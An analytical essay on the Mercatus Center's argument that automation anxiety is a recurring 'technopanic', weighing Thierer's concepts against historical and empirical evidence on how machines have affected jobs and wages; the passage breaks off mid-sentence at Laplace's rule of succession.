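# Automation anxiety as a recurring technopanic: the Mercatus Center's historical argument

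## What a technopanic is, and how the idea came to be applied to jobs

Automation anxiety is the fear that machines will remove jobs faster than new ones appear. Writers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, argue that this fear returns with each wave of technology and is usually overblown. They consider it a "technopanic", a reaction to a new technology that is out of proportion to the danger. They conclude that lawmakers should be very slow to restrict a machine over fears of what it might do.

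The best-known of these writers is Adam Thierer, who popularised the word "technopanic" in policy debate. According to the Mercatus Center's *Adam Thierer* page, he was a senior research fellow there from 2010 to 2022. He then moved to the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets. The R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer* profile lists earlier posts at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, and as president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation. Next TV's *Thierer Joins George Mason Mercatus Center* reported that his brief at Mercatus was media, free speech and the internet. It did not include labour markets, which explains a good deal about the form the idea took.

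Thierer's main statement of the technopanic argument is a law review article, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). Mercatus had already published a version as a working paper in February 2012, with a notice on the cover that the ideas are the author's and not official positions of the center. "The Mercatus argument" is therefore shorthand for the work of particular scholars there, mainly Thierer and his co-authors.

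### From moral panic to technopanic

Thierer defines a technopanic as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to the arrival or use of a new medium or technology, "especially by the young". He treats it as a variant of the moral panic, an older idea from sociology. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups of the 1960s whose seaside disturbances received heavy newspaper coverage. In Cohen's account, a moral panic occurs when a society comes to see a group or an episode as a threat to its values. The mass media present the threat in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians speak out against it, and experts offer diagnoses. A panic may lead to changes in the law or survive only in folklore.

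The word "technopanic" comes from Alice Marwick's 2008 essay *To Catch a Predator?*, which compared two American scares, one over online pornography in the mid-1990s and one over sexual predators on the social networking site MySpace a decade later. She identified three features of technopanics: they focus on new media, they treat young people's use of those media as a sickness, and they lead to attempts to control either young people or the companies that serve them. Thierer adopted the word the following month in a blog post, *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008), and called her essay a masterpiece. Marwick acknowledged that both scares had roots in legitimate concerns and wrote that the extent of the harm was not her main subject, but she concluded that the furor over MySpace was disproportionate.

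Thierer's article adds the concept of "threat inflation", which he calls the rhetorical device most crucial to all technopanics. The term comes from foreign policy studies, where the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall use it for attempts by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". In his clearest example, a blogger reported in November 2011 that Russian hackers had attacked a water utility in Springfield, Illinois, and made a pump fail. A state intelligence centre issued a report, The Washington Post ran the story, and a congressman with a bill to regulate utilities called the incident a wake-up call. Federal investigators then found that a contractor for the plant had logged on remotely to check its systems while travelling in Russia. The pump had failed for an unrelated mechanical and electrical reason.

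### Why fears spread

Thierer starts from psychology, arguing that people judge risk poorly and give vivid events more weight than common ones. He then lists six causes of pessimism about information technology.

- Older people distrust what the young take up.
- Nostalgia makes the past look better than it was. Thierer also puts here the economist Bryan Caplan's "pessimistic bias", the tendency of voters to overestimate economic problems and underestimate how well the economy performs.
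- Bad news sells, and audiences are eager for it.
- Special interests gain from alarm. Charities raise money on a growing problem, vendors sell protection against it, and firms talk up the dangers of a rival's product, as Microsoft and Google did when each urged regulators to look at the other.
- Academics and intellectuals look down on what the masses enjoy.
- People expect media to sway others more than themselves, a pattern that psychologists call the third-person effect.

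Thierer describes a fear cycle in which people and organisations reinforce one another's alarm, wittingly or not. He takes the idea from Christopher Ferguson of Texas A&M University, who drew a "moral panic wheel" for the dispute over violent video games. Researchers who have staked their reputations on a danger publish alarming results, and journalists report the most negative of them because an anxious public wants to read them. Politicians use the reports to show concern. Funders then find it easier to pay for more research on a problem than for a study that may find nothing to worry about. The economist Julian Simon had described a similar loop in environmental debates, in which a claim becomes something "everyone knows" and the next round starts from there. Thierer suspects that the cycles are now faster and that each panic is milder as a result. The cycle explains how a fear spreads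 but not whether it is true, since a well-founded fear could spread the same way.

### The fear appeal, and job loss as an example

Thierer borrows a scheme from Douglas Walton, a theorist of argument, to test a fear on its merits. Walton divides an appeal to fear into a "fearful situation" premise (this situation is fearful to you), a conditional premise (if you carry out some action, the bad consequences will happen to you) and a conclusion (you should not carry out the action).

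Thierer applies the scheme to violent video games and raises four objections to the argument for banning them. The premises may lack solid evidence, and may mistakenly assume that whatever came before an event caused it. Other factors, such as a child's family or state of mind, may explain the violence. The premises also treat all children as if they react the same way. Finally, even if the games do harm some children, a ban does not follow, because parents can screen what their children play or teach them about it.

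He does not run job loss through the scheme in the 2013 article, but it goes in easily:

- Fearful situation premise: Machines will soon do so much of the work that people like you will not find a job.
- Conditional premise: If we let firms install these machines freely, that will happen to you.
- Conclusion: We should not let firms install them freely.

A sceptic would want more evidence than a factory that bought robots and then cut its staff. That is displacement, the loss of particular jobs or tasks to machines, which can go on for years without any fall in total employment. A claim of technological unemployment, meaning temporary or permanent joblessness caused by labour-saving technology, is much larger and needs figures for a whole economy. The factory may also have cut staff because it lost orders to a competitor or shrank in a recession, which would weaken the case further. So far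 the scheme works about as well for robots as for video games, but researchers can study children who have already played the games, whereas much of the fear about jobs concerns machines that firms have yet to install.

The point that people's reactions vary is weaker when applied to jobs. Automation does affect workers differently, and a machine that replaces a typist may raise the pay of the engineer who maintains it. But the typist never claimed that everyone would lose, so an average across all workers doesn't address her loss.

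Thierer's point about alternatives is probably the most useful to his case, because it holds even if the fear is well founded. Retraining, or income support between jobs, might deal with the harm at a lower cost than limiting machines. But this point counts only against restrictions and doesn't show that the fear is wrong, so it doesn't challenge someone who fears automation and asks only for better unemployment insurance.

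Thierer treats fear appeals in technology policy as logical fallacies or as arguments that rest on myths. But the form of a fear appeal does not seem fallacious in itself, since "If you touch that wire you will get a shock" has the same form and is good advice. Judging a fear appeal requires checking whether its premises are true.

### From children online to workers

The 2013 article barely discusses work. Its case studies of threat inflation cover cybersecurity, child safety, privacy and media mergers. Even the economic cases concern corporate power. Critics of the merger of AOL and Time Warner in 2000 warned of "new totalitarianisms", and three years later the combined company had reported losses of $99 billion. Thierer mentions lost jobs only once, in passing, when he writes that a society that wants economic progress must learn to cope with industrial disruptions, "job displacements"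 and other shifts. He treats displacement as a real harm that people have to live with.

Marwick's three characteristics fit jobs even less well, since two of them concern the young. Thierer had already loosened them in 2013 by noting that some technopanics go beyond children to values such as privacy and security. A 2017 Mercatus paper on AI by Thierer and his co-authors applied the argument to employment. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes the old definition but stops just before the words "especially by the young", so the quoted part covers any intense response to any technology.

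Stretching the term to cover jobs blurs a difference in who is afraid and of what. A lawmaker alarmed by MySpace was judging the conduct of other people, many of them a generation younger, on a site he may never have used. A weaver or copywriter who fears for her wages is judging her own prospects. She has a material stake in being right, and she often knows the work better than the people who tell her not to worry. Some of the six causes therefore explain little of her fear, including the generation gap and the third-person effect, which concerns what people believe about others. Sensational news and special interests can still mislead her.

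Sociologists would also ask what is *moral* about such a fear. David Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, considers both soul-searching and the sense that the bad conduct is a symptom of something deeper essential to Cohen's concept. Cohen himself, in the introduction to a later edition, excluded the scare over BSE ("mad cow disease") because people saw the risk as more technical than moral. Fear of losing a job to a machine looks closer to the BSE scare than to the one over MySpace, although it can take a moral turn when people blame greedy employers.

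### Does "panic" assume what it should prove?

Thierer's formal definition of a technopanic requires only that a reaction be intense, and an intense reaction may be justified. But he also regards threat inflation, or exaggerating a danger, as crucial to every technopanic. Nobody can therefore know that a reaction is a technopanic until somebody has measured the danger, and a writer who uses the word before then is assuming that the danger has been exaggerated.

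Cohen lists disproportionality as one of five elements of a moral panic, along with concern, hostility, consensus and volatility. He reports critics' complaint that sociologists have no agreed measure of it and simply prefer their own view of what is excessive. He answers that in many cases it can be measured by counting. If there are about 200 fake asylum claims a year, talk of a country "flooded" with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion, whatever one's politics. He adds that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it is unreal. Popular use of the term is less careful. Speaking at the British Academy in 2007, Garland observed that the charge of moral panic had become "an essential move" in public argument about risk, used to deflate exaggeration, though it began as a rigorously defined concept.

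Thierer's better cases pass Cohen's test. He could answer the fear of predators on MySpace with a 2002 study for the US Department of Justice, in which only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions were the kind of stranger kidnapping that parents most dread. The study predates MySpace, which slightly weakens it as evidence. A similar count for jobs is harder, because it would have to cover how many jobs disappear and appear, how long people wait between them, and what the new ones pay. Most of those numbers are not yet available for a technology that is only now arriving.

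### Resilience, precaution and permissionless innovation

Thierer acknowledges that data breaches cost people money and that some children come to harm online. He argues that people usually deal with real problems like these best by learning to cope with them. He sets out four responses to a technological risk, from the most restrictive to the least: prohibition, anticipatory regulation, resilience (education, labelling and tools with which people can protect themselves) and adaptation through trial and error. Societies adapt to hammers, for example, even though hammers injure people every day, but he accepts that prohibition may be right for uranium. For technologies between these extremes, he wants a presumption in favour of experiment, which evidence of clear harm can overturn, and he wants any regulation to expire unless lawmakers can justify keeping it.

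Thierer argues against the precautionary principle, by which he means the rule that the law should restrict an innovation until its makers show that it is harmless. Many people who favour precaution ask for less than this. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that the principle sets a burden of proof that nobody can meet. He also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who called the approach "trial without error" and argued that if people may not act until they know the outcome, they learn nothing and continue to live with existing hazards.

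Under the opposite default, permissionless innovation, the law allows a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and people fix problems as they arise. Thierer (2014) defends this approach in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book Mercatus published. Legal writers still draw on the book. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites its account of the "precautionary mindset" to support the view that the instinct to legislate is often stronger than the case for it.

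The default policy determines who must produce evidence. Under strict precaution, the maker of a machine must show that no worker will suffer, which few makers could do because a labour-saving machine nearly always displaces somebody. Under permissionless innovation, the worker must make a compelling case about harm that has mostly not happened yet. For both, the largest body of evidence available is how earlier machines affected work.

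## The historical case that fears of job loss are usually overblown

Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, gave the fullest Mercatus version of the historical case. Most of the paper argues against new rules for AI, but a section of about eleven pages, "Automation and the Future of Work", deals with jobs. The authors do not number their steps. The argument runs roughly as follows:

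1. Waves of labour-saving technology have repeatedly brought fears that people would run out of work.
2. Mass unemployment did not follow.
3. Economists can explain why: machines make goods cheaper, create work alongside themselves and lead to products that nobody had thought of.
4. Present fears of mass unemployment are therefore probably overblown too.

This argument relies on past cases, so its strength depends on how many there are and whether they are interpreted correctly, and some of them are not.

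### The recurring fears

The oldest example is Aristotle, who, according to the Mercatus Center paper, feared mass unemployment and idleness more than 2,000 years ago. The passage from his *Politics* quoted in a footnote does not support this. Aristotle says that if tools could do their own work, such as shuttles that wove by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. He does not predict such tools or express any fear of them.

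When the monk Johannes Trithemius attacked the printing press in the late 1400s, he was worried about the monastic way of life, not wages. Thierer and colleagues concede that the pessimists who expected machines to replace monks were correct, but point out that libraries, newspapers and a wider public for writers followed. The scribes therefore support the argument as an example of displacement alongside new work elsewhere, but they are a poor example of an overblown fear.

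The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, feared for their livelihoods. The Mercatus Center paper places them in a wave of machine-breaking that began in the late eighteenth century, and replies that the next two centuries brought tremendous improvements in the quality of life. This is evidence against predictions of permanent ruin, but hardly against a weaver's fear for his own wages, since he could not wait two centuries for the improvements.

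The 1963 example is much better because it is a warning about employment in general, made at a known date, that turned out wrong. In July of that year, the cover of LIFE magazine announced that automation had arrived, that jobs were going scarce and that this was the "point of no return for everybody". *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, gives more examples. In 1927 the US labour secretary asked whether automatic machinery would leave the country with chronic and increasing unemployment. In 1962 President Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned of massive unemployment problems over the next 30 to 40 years, a period that has now passed.

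Mass unemployment arrived a few years after the 1927 warning, although few economists blame machinery for the Great Depression. Still, these cases are good evidence that the fear recurs, and commentators continue to use them. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, suggests that the episode may hold a lesson for people worried about automation today.

### What happened to employment

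Farming is the best evidence in Osborne and Frey (2018) that new jobs replace those lost to machines. *Automation and the future of work* puts agriculture's share of the American workforce at over 40 per cent in 1900 and under 2 per cent now. Machines replaced millions of farm jobs, but no comparable number of people are out of work as a result. The change took several generations, though, so much of it could happen as farmers' children chose other occupations.

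The Mercatus paper also cites a 2014 survey of 200 years of technology and jobs by economists at the consultancy Deloitte. They concluded that when a machine replaces a person, the result is faster growth and, in time, rising employment, though "in time" does not specify how long that takes. Population, education and trade also grew over those two centuries, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of machines in a long historical series. Still, the record is strong evidence against the idea that machines steadily reduce the amount of work in a country.

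Colin Lewis, a behavioural economist, reported 1.25 million new jobs at companies that use many industrial robots. According to Assembly Magazine's *Study* (2016), this figure covers the 62 corporations with the most robots, whose payrolls grew by more than 20 per cent between the end of 2009 and the end of 2014. The economy was recovering from a deep recession in those years. A company with rising sales may also hire people and buy robots at the same time, in which case the robots did not cause the hiring.

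Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found this pattern in data on 57,110 French manufacturers from 1994 to 2013. Firms that imported robots had already been growing faster than others, and their lead in employment shrank afterwards. The researchers also looked at firms that were likely to automate for technical reasons, because they employed many replaceable workers in industries well suited to robots. Among these firms, automation led to job losses. The question is not quite settled, since Philippe Aghion and his colleagues found positive effects in the same French data when they measured investment in industrial equipment more broadly.

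Looking only at firms that use robots also misses the effect on their competitors. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that French adopters expanded at the expense of rival firms. MIT News reports that hours worked rose by 10.9 per cent at the adopting firms, while a 20-percentage-point rise in robot use went with a 3.2 per cent fall in employment across the industry. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, report similar results for the Netherlands, where employment rose by about 4 per cent at adopting firms and fell at their competitors.

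None of this refutes the Mercatus argument, which concerns whole economies. A worker who leaves manufacturing may find a job in a shop or a hospital, and Acemoglu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, cite German evidence that growth elsewhere made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots removed. But Lewis's count adds almost no support to the Mercatus argument.

Thierer and colleagues' last argument is that new kinds of jobs are hard to predict. From the recruitment site Glassdoor's 2015 list of the 25 best-paid jobs in demand, they pick out eleven in information technology, from software architect to data scientist. They write that official reports from the 1970s and 1980s never mention these professions because nobody had yet envisioned them. Their footnote cites a 1984 evaluation of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of employment by industry, which is the wrong place to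 look for job titles. At least one of the professions had also been envisioned by then, since people were already talking about software engineering in the late 1960s. The general point still holds, because hardly anyone in 1975 foresaw how many people would work with computers. But if nobody can foresee the new jobs, nobody can be sure there will be enough of them. Thierer and colleagues fill this gap with a quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen, who is confident that people will be creative enough to find something to do.

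### Why machines need not reduce employment

The mechanism matters more than any single example because it gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. The explanation starts with what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that the amount of work to be done is fixed. If it were fixed, every task a machine took over would leave less work for people. Thierer and colleagues use the term "Luddite fallacy" for nearly the same idea.

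The amount of work is not fixed, partly because people buy more of a good when its price falls. The price elasticity of demand measures how much more they buy. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 1.5 per cent.

Suppose a mill employs 100 people to make 1,000 metres of cloth a day. A new loom halves the labour needed for each metre, and competition halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant *e*, sales are multiplied by 2ᵉ and employment by ½ × 2ᵉ, or 2ᵉ⁻¹.

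| Elasticity of demand | Metres sold per day | Workers needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | up 41% |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | down 29% |

Whether the loom creates or destroys jobs therefore depends on the market. The example also favours job creation by assuming that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed per metre. If the price fell by only a quarter, even at an elasticity of 1.5 the mill would sell about 1,540 metres and need only 77 workers.

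In practice the price does usually fall by less, since somebody has to pay for the machine. Bonfiglioli and colleagues include this cost in their model of a firm. There, further automation raises employment only if

(σ − 1) × ln(w/r) > 1/(1 − κ),

where σ is the elasticity of demand, w/r is the cost of labour relative to that of the capital that replaces it, and κ is the share of tasks already automated. If labour costs twice as much as capital, even the first step of automation raises the firm's employment only when the elasticity exceeds about 2.4.

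Even when a mill sheds workers, demand for workers can rise elsewhere. In the bottom row of the table, customers pay half as much per metre and buy 41 per cent more, so they spend 29 per cent less on cloth. They can spend the difference on other things, which people have to be employed to make. Farming probably followed this course, because people do not eat twice as much when food costs half as much. Farm employment collapsed while employment elsewhere grew.

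New machines also create supporting jobs. Thierer and colleagues quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, who list the mechanics, supervisors and accountants that early factories required. Mokyr and his co-authors give even more weight to new products, which created whole sectors that economists of the time did not anticipate.

The same quotation contains a condition that the Mercatus paper does not discuss. Mokyr and his co-authors write that early nineteenth-century machinery "could only replace a limited number of human activities". Spending freed by automation creates jobs for people only where they can still do the new work better or more cheaply than machines. The lump-of-labour fallacy is a bad argument for expecting mass unemployment, but rejecting it does not guarantee that new work will always grow as fast as machines take over the old.

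### The 47 per cent estimate

The main figure the paper disputes comes from a University of Oxford study. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks of each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using nine features of each occupation that were likely to hinder automation, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, and counted those above 0.7 as high-risk.

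The model reproduced the researchers' own labels well, scoring nearly 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That shows their judgements were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. Other researchers arrived at much lower figures. Osborne and Frey mention 9 per cent from a group at the University of Mannheim and 14 per cent from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but argue that both are too low.

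The 47 per cent figure measures susceptibility to automation. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not trying to forecast changes in the mix of occupations. In 2018 they protested that the study "wasn't even a prediction", but many readers had taken it for one. Deloitte's *Machines*, a later briefing, describes the 2013 paper as speculating that the new technologies would cause significant job losses. Frey and Osborne had given such readers some encouragement by also writing that high-probability occupations were likely to be taken over by computers "relatively soon".

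Thierer and colleagues correctly report Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation. They reply that it is very unlikely that 47 per cent of workers will be unemployed for the rest of their lives, and they cite farming as a precedent. This is reasonable, but Frey and Osborne did not claim otherwise. Frey and Osborne used the farming example themselves to show that a very large share of jobs can be automatable without mass unemployment.

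Later data go against the apocalyptic reading. Frey and Osborne started from about 143 million American jobs in 2010, a year of high unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) puts the total at 170 million in 2024 and projects 175.2 million for 2034. The risk scores also did not predict very well which occupations would shrink. ITIF (2022) found that insurance underwriters, rated among the jobs most at risk, grew by 16.4 per cent between 2013 and 2021, while recreational therapists, rated the safest, declined by 8.9 per cent. Across all occupations, the correlation between risk and job loss was only 0.26.

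The relationship between automation risk and job growth is weak, but it exists. A 2021 OECD study by Georgieff and Milanez followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in all of them, but by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs compared with 18 per cent in low-risk ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects modest declines to 2034 in office support, sales and production work, all groups in which Frey and Osborne saw high risk.

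Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, also uses official projections to argue against mass job loss, although that sets one forecast against another. Employment outcomes are better evidence. They rule out the collapse in employment that the alarmed readers expected during the 2010s, but they don't disprove an estimate of what computers *could* do, because firms may not yet have used them that way. The OECD figures also stop in 2019, before language models could do much office work.

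### What the authors concede

Thierer and colleagues expect automation to cause "some degree of asymmetrical transitory unemployment", meaning temporary joblessness that hits some industries harder than others. They accept that many people are unprepared for the automation of their jobs, and that nobody can predict with much certainty what labour markets will look like in a decade or two.

The Mercatus Center also takes seriously the economist James Bessen's argument that technology spreads faster than the skills to use it. In the American textile industry, he argues, large numbers of ordinary workers had to learn on the job, and employers had to find new ways to organise them. Bessen concludes that decades may pass before these workers share in the benefits of a major new technology. This is in tension with the Center's confidence that society adjusts, because an adjustment that long can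 take up most of a career.

The Mercatus Center says policymakers must carefully consider wage stagnation and rising inequality. It cites the MIT economist David Autor, who found that workers without a college education earned about 66 per cent as much as graduates until the 1980s and just over 50 per cent by the late 2000s. It also cites Maarten Goos and Alan Manning, who found that the labour market has polarised. Assembly work and data entry are repetitive and easy to automate, while shelf-stacking and waiting on tables need physical coordination that machines lack. Workers in the middle of the labour market have therefore fared worse than those at either end. Autor finds that technology has pushed many of them into lower-skilled jobs instead of permanent unemployment, a loss that total employment figures would not show.

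As remedies, the authors favour more college enrolment and training for work that calls for creativity, compassion or subtle communication. They suggest that Congress might rework trade adjustment assistance, a 1962 scheme for workers harmed by imports, into "automation adjustment assistance", though they consider the existing programme seriously flawed.

They describe a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, without endorsing it. They trace the idea to Milton Friedman's negative income tax and note that libertarians, conservatives and progressives all have versions of it. Supporters disagree about how to fund it and whether it should replace existing welfare or add to it.

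They seem more favorable to the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the incomes of low-paid workers through the tax system. It cost $67 billion in 2015 and, by the figures they cite, had lifted 9.4 million Americans out of poverty. Because it goes only to people with earnings, it preserves the incentive to work. They write that the answer may be a combination of policies, perhaps with help from civil society.

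All this changes the conclusion more than *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* acknowledges. It calls automation a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, economists' term for a change in which the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers. That test doesn't require anyone to pay, but the paper then adds such a requirement by saying that society must look forward to the changes "as long as" the losers are "appropriately compensated". A worker who doubts that the money will come can accept every historical example in the paper and still be worried. The Mercatus Center's two-page summary, which has the same title, includes the 1963 magazine cover and the promise of new occupations but none of the remedies.

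### "Technopanic" in *Reason* and in Oregon

In *Save the Robots from the Humans!*, an article presenting the paper to readers of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, O'Sullivan wrote that fears of AI, including fears for jobs, had grown into what "could become a full-blown technopanic" among academics and lawyers. The paper's section on work never uses the word "technopanic".

Her claims about work are bolder than the paper's. She wrote that new jobs almost always exceed the old ones in number and quality, and that even the most alarming study finds that the vast majority of workers will be just fine. Frey and Osborne's study, which she and her co-authors had discussed, put 47 per cent of jobs at high risk and made no finding about how the workers would fare.

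Michael Farren and Jennifer Huddleston Skees used the word "technopanic" even more loosely in *Understanding Oregon's Gas-Fueled Technopanic*, a January 2018 opinion piece for the Mercatus Center. Oregon had long required attendants to pump drivers' petrol. Price (2018) reported that a new law let drivers in counties with fewer than 40,000 people pump their own, in some places only at night, and that residents' horrified comments spread online. Farren and Skees called this reaction a minor technopanic, although they noted that most of the country had used self-service pumps since the 1970s.

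Farren and Skees also argued that people whose livelihoods are under threat often stoke such panics. Their example is the British railway industry, which encouraged the nineteenth-century laws that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every car. It is easier to criticise railway companies for defending a monopoly than petrol attendants for defending their jobs, and Farren and Skees do not discuss how many attendants might lose work or what they would do next. Oregon adopted its attendant rule in 1951 both for safety and to protect jobs, according to the state's own *Self-Serve Fueling*. Trueherz (2024) reported in *How Many Oregonians Does It Take to Fill a Tank?* that when Oregon extended self-service to its cities in 2023, stations there could offer it at no more than half their pumps and still had to have an attendant present.

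## Whether the record shows the fears were wrong, and whether it predicts the future

The Mercatus argument relies mostly on total employment, which recovered after earlier waves of machinery. But workers who feared a machine usually worried about their own jobs and wages, and many were right.

### British wages during industrialisation

In Britain, wages lagged behind output for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. In Allen's model, the new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners invested part of those profits, and wages kept pace with output only once there was enough capital to make full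 use of the inventions.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes Allen's account of who gained. His newer data put the rise in output per worker at 38 per cent. He also points out that there are two ways to adjust pay for prices. The prices of what workers bought show how well they lived, but their share of national income depends on the prices of what the country produced:

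labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Britain produced a lot of cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper, so pay rose faster relative to the price of output than relative to the cost of living. Crafts finds that labour's share of income rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas in Allen's data it fell to 44.4 per cent. Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly.

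This is a good reply to the claim that machines shifted income from workers to owners, but it doesn't show that workers became better off. Crafts keeps Allen's series for living standards, in which real earnings rose by just 11.6 per cent in the 50 years to 1820. Other historians estimate larger gains. Gregory Clark puts the rise between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5 per cent, though neither Allen nor Crafts finds his wage data convincing.

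An average also doesn't show how much the worst-affected workers lost. The Mercatus paper supports its case by quoting Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, who are optimists. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), they argue that the Industrial Revolution did not cause large-scale technological unemployment. But they also report that factories quite rapidly wiped out the hand-loom weavers after 1815, and that the real incomes of most home-based workers and independent artisans fell while factory wages rose. They add that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

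Allen, in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, describes how those weavers had earlier prospered because factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s and demand for weavers soared. Their "golden age" ended when power looms took over the weaving. A worker whose pay has risen because of one machine therefore can't assume that the next will raise it too.

The cheap yarn also ended hand spinning, which casts some doubt on the optimists' claim about unemployment. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population, nearly all of them women. There were no unemployment statistics, so he compared surveys by travelling writers with the answers that 1,563 parishes gave to an official inquiry into poor relief in 1834. In 34 per cent of the parishes there was little or irregular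 work for women, and in 14 per cent there was none. The new textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

The parish answers are a rough measure, and rapid population growth may also have left women short of work. Still, several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. If Schneider is right, this was large-scale technological unemployment that lasted for decades. He calls the case atypical because few machines have replaced so large an occupation or raised productivity so much.

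### Telephone operators, bootmakers and robots

Telephone operators are probably the best-documented case of what automation does to individual workers. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with dial equipment in over half of its network, one city at a time. The timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not until March 1939.

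In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences to separate the effect of the machines from other changes at the time. They traced operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow women who changed their names on marriage. They compared operators in cities that changed over with operators in cities that did not, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

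Operators in the automated cities were 8 percentage points less likely to hold the same job ten years later. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The women still working had moved, on average, into occupations that paid 5 per cent less, while comparable operators elsewhere had moved into ones that paid 8 per cent more.

Younger women fared much better. The number who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a changeover. This removed nearly 2 per cent of the jobs held by white American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired, but the share of that group in work did not fall. They became typists and secretaries, or took lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This is some of the best evidence for the Mercatus claim that new work replaces old, but job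 losses outweighed the new work in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

When English bootmaking mechanised, by contrast, few working bootmakers lost their jobs, but young men stopped entering the craft. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) gives the abstract of the study behind this finding, in which the economic historian Hillary Vipond used census records from 1851 to 1911. Over that period, 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared. Bootmakers adopted machines slowly enough for the older men to finish their careers, whereas a telephone exchange could switch overnight. The speed of a change may therefore determine which generation loses work.

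Industrial robots caused net losses for whole districts. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) divided the United States into areas within which people commute to work. They measured each area's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries before the robots arrived with the later spread of robots in each industry. They used data on that spread from European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, so that problems specific to American firms would not distort the results.

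Between 1990 and 2007, about one extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work in an exposed area by 0.39 percentage points relative to an area with no exposure, and reduced wages by 0.77 per cent. The national effects were smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42 per cent, because other areas benefited from cheaper goods. These estimates depend on a model of trade between areas and may not capture new kinds of work that take longer to appear. The national employment effect amounts to about two fewer people in work per thousand, which is a real loss but far short of the end of work.

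### Whose fear was a panic?

The Mercatus authors can reply that they never denied any of this, since their 2017 paper expects some "transitory unemployment". That defends their forecast about total employment, but it also means that fewer of the fears can be called a "panic".

If a 30-year-old operator in Lawrence in 1923 feared that machines would leave American women without work, she was wrong, and "panic" might be a fair description. If she feared losing her career and ending up in a worse-paid job, her fear was reasonable. But the 7-point difference means that the machines did not change whether most operators her age were working ten years later, so predicting certain ruin would have been an exaggeration.

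Unemployment can be "transitory" for an economy because younger people find other work, even if the people who lost their jobs never recover. "Technopanic" therefore fits some predictions about the whole economy, like the one on the 1963 magazine cover, better than it fits people's fears for their own livelihoods.

### How much do false alarms predict?

Even if every past alarm was false, it would take a further argument to show that the next one will be too. Any case belongs to many groups, and the past frequency depends on the group chosen, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. An insurer pricing a policy for a 20-year-old with a vintage car can use the accident record of young drivers or that of vintage cars, and the two may lead to very different prices. Similarly, a new machine could be grouped with all labour-saving machines since 1770, or only with those that do mental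 work.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice matters. If *s* out of *n* past alarms were real, the chance that the next one is real is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

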